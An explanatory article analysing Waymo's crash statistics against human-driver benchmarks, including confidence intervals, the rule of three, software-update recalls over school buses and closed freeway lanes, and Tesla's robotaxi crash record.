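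Waymo's cars are newer than the average human-driven car and have more safety features, but this explains little of the difference in injury claims. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims than the average human-driven car and 90 percent fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. No similar comparison exists with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

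Waymo's cars also sometimes drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that there were also 82 percent fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed.

### Rear-end crashes and needless braking

Phantom braking would be most likely to cause front-to-rear crashes, in which one vehicle runs into the back of another. Among the main crash types, this is where Waymo's advantage is smallest:

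| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, but only about a sixth of those in the benchmark.

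The published totals don't show how often the Waymo was the vehicle in front, but airbag deployments give some indication. At least one vehicle's airbags deployed in 34 of Waymo's front-to-rear crashes, while the Waymo's own airbags deployed in only about 14 crashes of all types. That leaves at least about 20 of the 34 in which only another vehicle's airbags deployed. Front airbags deploy mainly in a vehicle that runs into something, so in most of these crashes another driver probably hit the Waymo from behind.

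The benchmark also limits how much harm needless braking can have done. Because it counts vehicles, it includes both cars in a typical rear-end crash, so the car was in front in about 85 of its 169 cases. Even if another driver ran into the Waymo in all of Waymo's 88 cases, Waymos were hit from behind about as often as human drivers are. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the 85 would be about 57, and Waymo's rate could be up to 50 percent higher than the human one. Needless braking might explain part of such a gap, but so might ordinary caution, such as stopping at an amber light when the driver behind expects the car to go through.

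Linking a crash to a phantom obstacle would require knowing what the car braked for, but federal crash reports describe what the vehicles did, not what their perception systems detected. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces one from February 2026, in which a Waymo was standing at a railway crossing in Mountain View, California. It was in a collision involving an SUV that had stopped directly behind it. The gates had just lifted, but the red lights were still flashing, so the Waymo had an obvious reason to stand still. If a car brakes on an open road, such a report may not show whether the obstacle was real. The available data therefore don't show whether any of the 88 crashes resulted from needless braking.

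### What 271 million miles can prove

Waymo reports its serious crashes as a rounded rate, but the number of crashes can be calculated from two other published figures. Its cars had 55 fewer serious crashes than the benchmark, a reduction of 94.82 percent. The benchmark is therefore 58 crashes (55 ÷ 0.9482), and Waymo's cars had three. The city figures imply that two were in San Francisco and one was in Phoenix.

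The count of three is so small that chance could easily have made it two or six. If crashes happen independently at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. For three crashes, the 95 percent confidence interval for the long-run average is 0.62 to 8.77. If the average were 8.77, three or fewer crashes would happen only 2.5 percent of the time, and if it were 0.62, three or more would be equally rare. Dividing these limits by 58 gives between 1 and 15 percent of the human rate, so the true reduction is probably between 85 and 99 percent.

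This interval accounts only for chance. The benchmark could also be wrong, or the count of three could be too low, since Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious and can't always get one. But the benchmark would have to be more than six times too high for the upper end of the interval to reach the human rate. The evidence is strong that Waymo has fewer serious crashes than human drivers on surface streets in these cities.

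The evidence on deaths is much weaker. For a fleet that has had no deaths at all, statisticians use the rule of three, which also gave the test lengths in earlier sections. If the true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of driving N miles without one is

e^(−rN)

If a fleet has r deaths per mile on average, the probability of driving N miles without a death is about e^(-rN). This probability falls to 5 percent when rN is about 3, so after N miles without a death, we can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 3/N.

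In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, applied this to driverless cars. US traffic then killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers.

Waymo's cars have now driven almost that far, but their record doesn't settle the question. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and three would raise it to about 710 million. Waymo includes deaths among its serious crashes without listing them separately, and says it has not driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven, but about a fifth of the time they would cause one or none by chance. That rate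 also includes freeways and country roads, so it is a poor benchmark for city streets.

Waymo cites a simulation of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, instead of a death rate. Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This suggests the cars would prevent many deaths, but a simulated car may perceive the scene better than a real one would.

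### Software updates, new cities and remote help

The rule of three also assumes that the car stays the same. Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many software versions, because splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes to compare. By the same rule, a new version would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it beats the human benchmark. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, so this would take weeks, and the company might already be preparing the next version during that time.

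Even then, a bad update could go unnoticed. A version with five times Waymo's average rate of serious crashes would have a 45 percent chance of completing those 14 million miles without a serious crash. The pooled record, which covers the fleet's performance so far, would barely change. The safety of the next version depends on Waymo's testing.

Waymo also has too little data from Atlanta, one of its newer cities, to show that its cars are safer there than human drivers. It reports 100 percent fewer serious crashes in the Atlanta area, where its cars have driven 8.6 million miles. But human drivers would average only about two such crashes over that distance, and would have none about 15 percent of the time. None of the cities in Waymo's comparison gets much snow, so the record also doesn't show how well the cars perceive the road in a snowstorm.

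A crash rate also measures the whole system, not just perception. Stored maps show where to expect lanes and signals, and Waymo chooses where and in what weather its cars drive. The planner can keep enough distance to make a late detection harmless. When a car encounters something confusing, it can request more information about the scene from a remote assistance agent while its software continues to drive. If the agent identifies an object that the perception system has misread, the error doesn't appear in the crash rate. The published safety data don't include how often cars request this help.

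The crash record puts an upper limit only on the rate of perception errors that get past every safeguard. Three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles is one per 90 million miles, or about one per 4.5 million hours if the cars average 20 mph. Perception errors may have caused all three, or none. Errors that a wide safety margin or a quick correction made harmless could be thousands of times more common.

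The pedestrian figures provide the best indirect evidence of how often the cars fail to detect people. A car that often missed people in its path would hit some of them, yet Waymo's cars had only seven injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected from human drivers. Allowing for chance, the reduction is at least 84 percent. Either the cars rarely miss pedestrians in dangerous situations on these streets, or the rest of the system compensates for nearly all of those misses.

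### Failures that the crash rate doesn't show

Waymo's cars have also repeatedly broken safety rules, though without injuring anyone. To judge what these cases mean for perception, it helps to distinguish between failing to see something, failing to understand what it means, and making the wrong decision about it.

| Behaviour | Recall or investigation | Vehicles | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
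| Passing stopped school buses | Recall, December 2025 | 3,067 | Understanding, then deciding |
| Passing school buses after the update | Federal query, November 2026 | 2,895 | Unknown |
| Entering freeway construction zones | Recall decided in June 2026 | 3,871 | Recognising the zone, deciding, or both |
| Driving in closed freeway lanes | Recall, November 2026 | 4,488 | Unknown |
| Disobeying police hand signals | Recall, November 2026 | 4,488 | Probably understanding or deciding |

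The school-bus recall has the clearest explanation. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes cars that stopped or began to stop for a bus and then drove on too early. Waymo had programmed them not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. After an August 2025 update changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior, the cars detected the bus, but the software wrongly predicted what the bus was about to do and treated the waiting car as being in its way.

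Waymo identified the first such case on September 22, 2025, and installed a fix on all affected cars between November 5 and 17. It counted 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The problem shows that an update can introduce a fault that earlier mileage could not have revealed.

The violations continued after the correction. NTSB is investigating incidents in Austin on January 12 and 14, 2026, and has not determined their cause. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's school district had documented 19 violations in all, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. The original fault may have persisted, or the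 cars may have failed for another reason, such as not detecting the stop arm.

Accounts of the school-bus case give three vehicle counts. NHTSA's *Investigation PE25013* (2025) gives an estimate of 2,000 from October 2025, when the agency began its first inquiry. In the recall, Waymo counted 3,067 vehicles that had run the faulty software. The new query covers 2,895, perhaps because some of those cars have since left the fleet.

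Recognition errors may have contributed to Waymo's cars entering closed sections of freeway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which the cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo attributed the May events to the cars giving too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". Because the cars passed between the cones, they seem to have detected each cone but may not have recognised that the cones closed the lane.

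Waymo improved the software's recognition of construction zones, made cars slow down when they might be in one, and gave remote staff more ability to help. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on June 25. But Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, based on the new recall documents, that its cars had eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9.

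Another Waymo then tried to pass a rolling police roadblock on a California freeway, where a patrol car with flashing lights weaves slowly across the lanes to hold traffic back. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, explains that human drivers who have never seen one tend to hang back anyway. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it. It had probably detected the patrol car, since it tried to go around, but it did not treat the weaving as an instruction to stay behind.

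California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway driving nationwide on November 18 and filed the two new recalls the next day. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents but had no permanent remedy yet, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

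The recall over hand signals followed a collision. A Waymo had been following an officer's directions at an intersection when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. If that is what happened, the car needed only to keep the officer's last instruction in memory until it got a new one, even while it couldn't see the officer. Waymo finished updating its cars on November 6, before it filed the recall.

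The better supported figure for each November recall is 4,488 vehicles, which Rivers gives and which covers both the fifth and sixth generations of the system. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis, citing closed freeway lanes* notes one report that gives 3,871, but that number comes from the filing on the earlier construction-zone recall, which covered only fifth-generation cars capable of driverless freeway driving.

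Another recall, in May 2026, concerned cars that could detect a flooded road but respond wrongly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might slow but not stop after detecting water that could be too deep to cross.

Waymo wrote the recall filings, so these explanations are the company's own. They suggest that its cars more often misinterpret what a scene requires than fail to detect an object. If the perception system detects every cone but still classifies a closed lane as open, that is a perception error, and it can kill a road worker behind the cones.

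An excellent average can hide weaknesses like these, as well as failures confined to heavy rain. Waymo's headline comparison doesn't include the freeway incidents. To measure such a weakness, we would need a failure rate per encounter with a school bus or closed lane. Markey and Blumenthal want NHTSA to require reports of traffic violations and other dangerous incidents that don't end in a crash.

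### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, using cars that rely on cameras. Its crash record looks far worse than Waymo's, but is based on much less driving. *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026, or one every 57,000 miles.

The "4x worse" comparison is based on Tesla's own safety report, in which its human customers average one minor collision every 229,000 miles. Gioino also used a figure of one crash every 500,000 miles for the average American, attributed to NHTSA, which makes the robotaxis more than eight times worse. Chance alone doesn't explain the gap, because with 14 crashes, the 95 percent confidence interval for the robotaxis runs from one crash every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000, and even the better end is twice as bad as Tesla's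 figure for its customers.

The definitions don't match, however. Tesla has to report even the slightest contact involving its robotaxis. In two of the five newest crashes in the count, cars backed into fixed objects at 1 and 2 mph. Most human drivers would never report such a bump. NHTSA estimates that at least 60 percent of crashes that cause only property damage go unreported to police. In a more serious crash among the five, a car hit a fixed object at 17 mph while driving straight ahead. A perception error could have caused it, but Tesla withheld the description of the crash.

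Waymo makes a fairer comparison because it reports under the same federal rule. In June 2026, Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ are not crashing because they are not running* listed about 697 crash reports for Waymo and 18 for Tesla. Waymo's cars drove about 144 million miles between September 2025 and June 2026. Even if all 697 reports came from those nine months, Waymo would have had one crash every 207,000 miles, nearly four times the distance between crashes for Tesla's robotaxis as of January. The cities and the mix of streets differ, so this ratio is only a rough guide.

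Tesla's early miles, unlike Waymo's, also had a safety monitor, an employee who rode in the car and could intervene. The 14 crashes happened despite this supervision, and there might have been more without it. However, most of the 17 crashes that Tesla described in May 2026 were not its software's fault. Many were rear-end collisions or sideswipes by human drivers, a pattern also seen in Waymo's reports.

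Tesla has reported few crashes since January, but it has also run few cars. Electrek found only 31 active in one week of June 2026, 14 of them without a safety monitor or human driver. In the most recently reported crash, another driver hit a stationary Tesla from behind. Calculating a current crash rate would require more recent mileage figures, which Tesla doesn't have to include in its crash reports.

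If all 31 cars drove 100 miles a day, they would cover about 1.1 million miles a year. They would need more than 12 years without a serious crash to show that they beat the human benchmark Waymo uses. The 14 cars with no supervisor on board would need about 28 years.
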